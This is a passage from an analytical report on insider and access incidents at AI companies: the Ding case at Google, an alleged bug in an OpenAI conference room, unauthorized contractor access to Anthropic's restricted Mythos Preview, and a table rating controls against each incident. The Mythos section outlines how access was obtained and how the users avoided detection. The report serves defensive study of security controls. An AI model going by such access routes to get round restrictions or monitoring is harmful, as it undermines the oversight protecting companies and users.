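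In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went undetected for more than a year, which gives little assurance that a well-organised theft would be caught quickly.

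On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, about half of what Sudhish Ramesh got for deleting Cisco's virtual machines. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Business Today reports the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports it as $2,500. Ding is appealing against the remaining convictions. The US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

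### A recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI team that searches for listening devices found a small recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had plugged it into the back of a television and hidden it in toilet paper. OpenAI called the FBI, which arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan on 9 October. Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), he has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

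Prosecutors say the recorder had been in the room since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. Alfozan had no permission to use the room, but security cameras showed him near it on several dates, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

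The alleged recording may have gone on much longer than two days. Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, according to Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). If so, either the recorder that OpenAI found on the 30th had already been in use somewhere, or another device made the earlier recordings.

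From 24 to 30 September, according to the FBI, Alfozan asked a chatbot how to build, install and encrypt audio recorders. He used his wife's account, which OpenAI's monitoring of its staff would not have covered. But he also used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met outside partners. A company that monitored its staff's use of such tools could have seen those questions, although many employees ask where a meeting is.

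OpenAI told Fortune that it cut off the employee's network access, restricted his access to parts of the office, put him on leave and took his work equipment (Forlini 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). It coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disturbing the investigation. Prosecutors say he still got into the conference room again on 5 October and looked behind the television. Forlini calls this a continued breakdown in security. That may be right, but the visit also gave investigators footage of him looking for the recorder, and OpenAI has not said whether the company or the FBI deliberately allowed him to get in.

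The company has seen no sign that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. It said its own models had helped it understand the recorder and work out who had put it there.

It is also unproven that he was spying for anyone, and the complaint does not accuse him of espionage. Senior US officials spoke of foreign threats when they announced the arrest, and prosecutors have pointed to his ties to Saudi Arabia and to a one-way flight there he had booked for 12 October. But at a bail hearing on 24 November the judge said that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

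The judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond. His lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating. Jury selection is due to start on 20 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

Software controls on weights and prompts do not protect what executives say aloud. A physical search of the room was the control that worked.

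### Mythos Preview: one event or two

In April 2026, people outside Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had restricted to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. The press published one account on 21 April, and Anthropic published another in its August Risk Report. The accounts differ enough that they may not describe the same people.

A few members of a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The forum was a Discord chat, and one member worked for a contractor, according to Fortune (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group located the model by combining that member's login with details from a data breach at Mercor,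 a company that recruits people to train AI. It also reports that Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

According to The Next Web, the Risk Report describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. The report, as described there, does not mention a forum.

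| | Press reports, April | Risk Report, August |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A small group in a forum, one of them a contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling firms |
| How they got in | The contractor's login and details from the Mercor breach | A flaw that gave them an API key |
| How long | Since the announcement early in April | Several weeks, about two of them with Mythos Preview |
| Other models | Yes, according to Bloomberg's source | Yes |
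| What Anthropic said about the damage | No sign that it went beyond the contractor's systems | No loss of weights or customer data, and no breach of core networks |

The two accounts probably describe the same event. Both involve contractors, the same model and the same month. Bloomberg's article appeared about two weeks after the announcement, and Mythos Preview was exposed for about the same length of time, according to the Risk Report. The "outside tip" could well have been Bloomberg's request for comment. The accounts also differ less than they seem to over who was involved, because contractors who had obtained a key could have shared it with friends in a forum.

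But Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed the link, and the descriptions of how people got in do not match exactly. Two separate events would be worse, because two groups would have reached the company's most restricted product through its contractors in the same month.

Anthropic closed the route within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web. But detection was slow and depended on someone outside the company. For about two weeks, the contractors had access to Mythos Preview through feedback platforms where Anthropic's biological filters had not been running.

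Nobody has shown that the group did anything harmful. Bloomberg's source said its members had avoided hacking tasks, reportedly to escape notice. If that is true, they expected Anthropic to watch for attacks but not to question why these accounts were using the model at all.

### Incidents and controls

For each incident, the table gives a judgement on whether each control would have stopped it, shortened it or made no difference. Each column assumes the company had that control, working as intended, and none of the others. The two accounts of Mythos Preview share a row.

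These judgements rest on incomplete public information. For example, xAI has never explained how the May edit got past review, and a court may yet reject the case against Alfozan. Detection often came from outside the companies. Users exposed the first two Grok edits, and a tip led Anthropic to its contractors.

| Incident | Read-only production | Staged rollout | Supervised hotfixes | Equal monitoring | Outside checks |
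|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Stopped: a colleague would have had to approve the line | No difference: error rates do not show political bias | No difference: nobody claimed an emergency | Shortened: an alert on a prompt edit without an approver | Shortened: users did find the line by reading the prompt |
| Grok, May 2025 | Stopped: there would have been no way around review | No difference: whoever skipped review could have skipped the stages | Shortened: an alarm when the live prompt differed from the approved one | Shortened: an alert on an unreviewed edit at 3:15 am | No difference: users noticed the answers first |
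| Grok, July 2025 | No difference: the update seems to have been authorised | Shortened: a small release would have exposed the offensive answers | No difference: staff could already intervene | No difference: nobody is known to have misused access | No difference: the old instructions came in through code |
| ByteDance, 2024 | No difference: the team was training models, not serving users | No difference: the damage came before any release | No difference: it involved no urgent repair | Shortened: a log of who altered the shared code | No difference: an occasional audit would probably have missed it |
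| Google, 2022–23 | No difference: Ding copied files and changed nothing | No difference: it involved no release | No difference: he had ordinary access | Shortened: Google already had records of the uploads | No difference: auditors seldom examine one engineer's uploads |
| OpenAI, 2026 | No difference: the recorder was in a television | No difference: it involved no release | No difference: it involved no urgent repair | Shortened: by days at most, through questions about meeting rooms | No difference: the company's own search found the recorder |
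| Anthropic, April 2026 | No difference: the contractors changed nothing | No difference: the limited launch did not keep them out | No difference: the route was not an emergency one | Shortened: an alert on use outside assigned work | Shortened: outside testers might have found the flaw |

Equal monitoring looks better here than it would in practice. Six of its seven entries are "shortened", but those ratings depend on somebody reading the alert and following it up. Google's investigator received a correct alert about Ding and let him explain it away. Monitoring would also have done little to reduce the loss at Google unless it had caught Ding in 2022.

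Supervised hotfixes do badly in the table because nobody in these cases is known to have abused emergency access. The table leaves out their main benefit, which is to make read-only production workable. It also understates the value of staged rollouts, because an update seldom makes the news if the company withdraws it when it has reached only 1 percent of users.

Which controls would have mattered for the May edit depends on who was behind it. Read-only access to production would very probably have stopped an engineer acting alone. If the instruction came from the top of xAI, review and alerts would have done little to stop it. An outside body that received a record of every prompt change, including the name of whoever requested it, could at least have established which of these happened.
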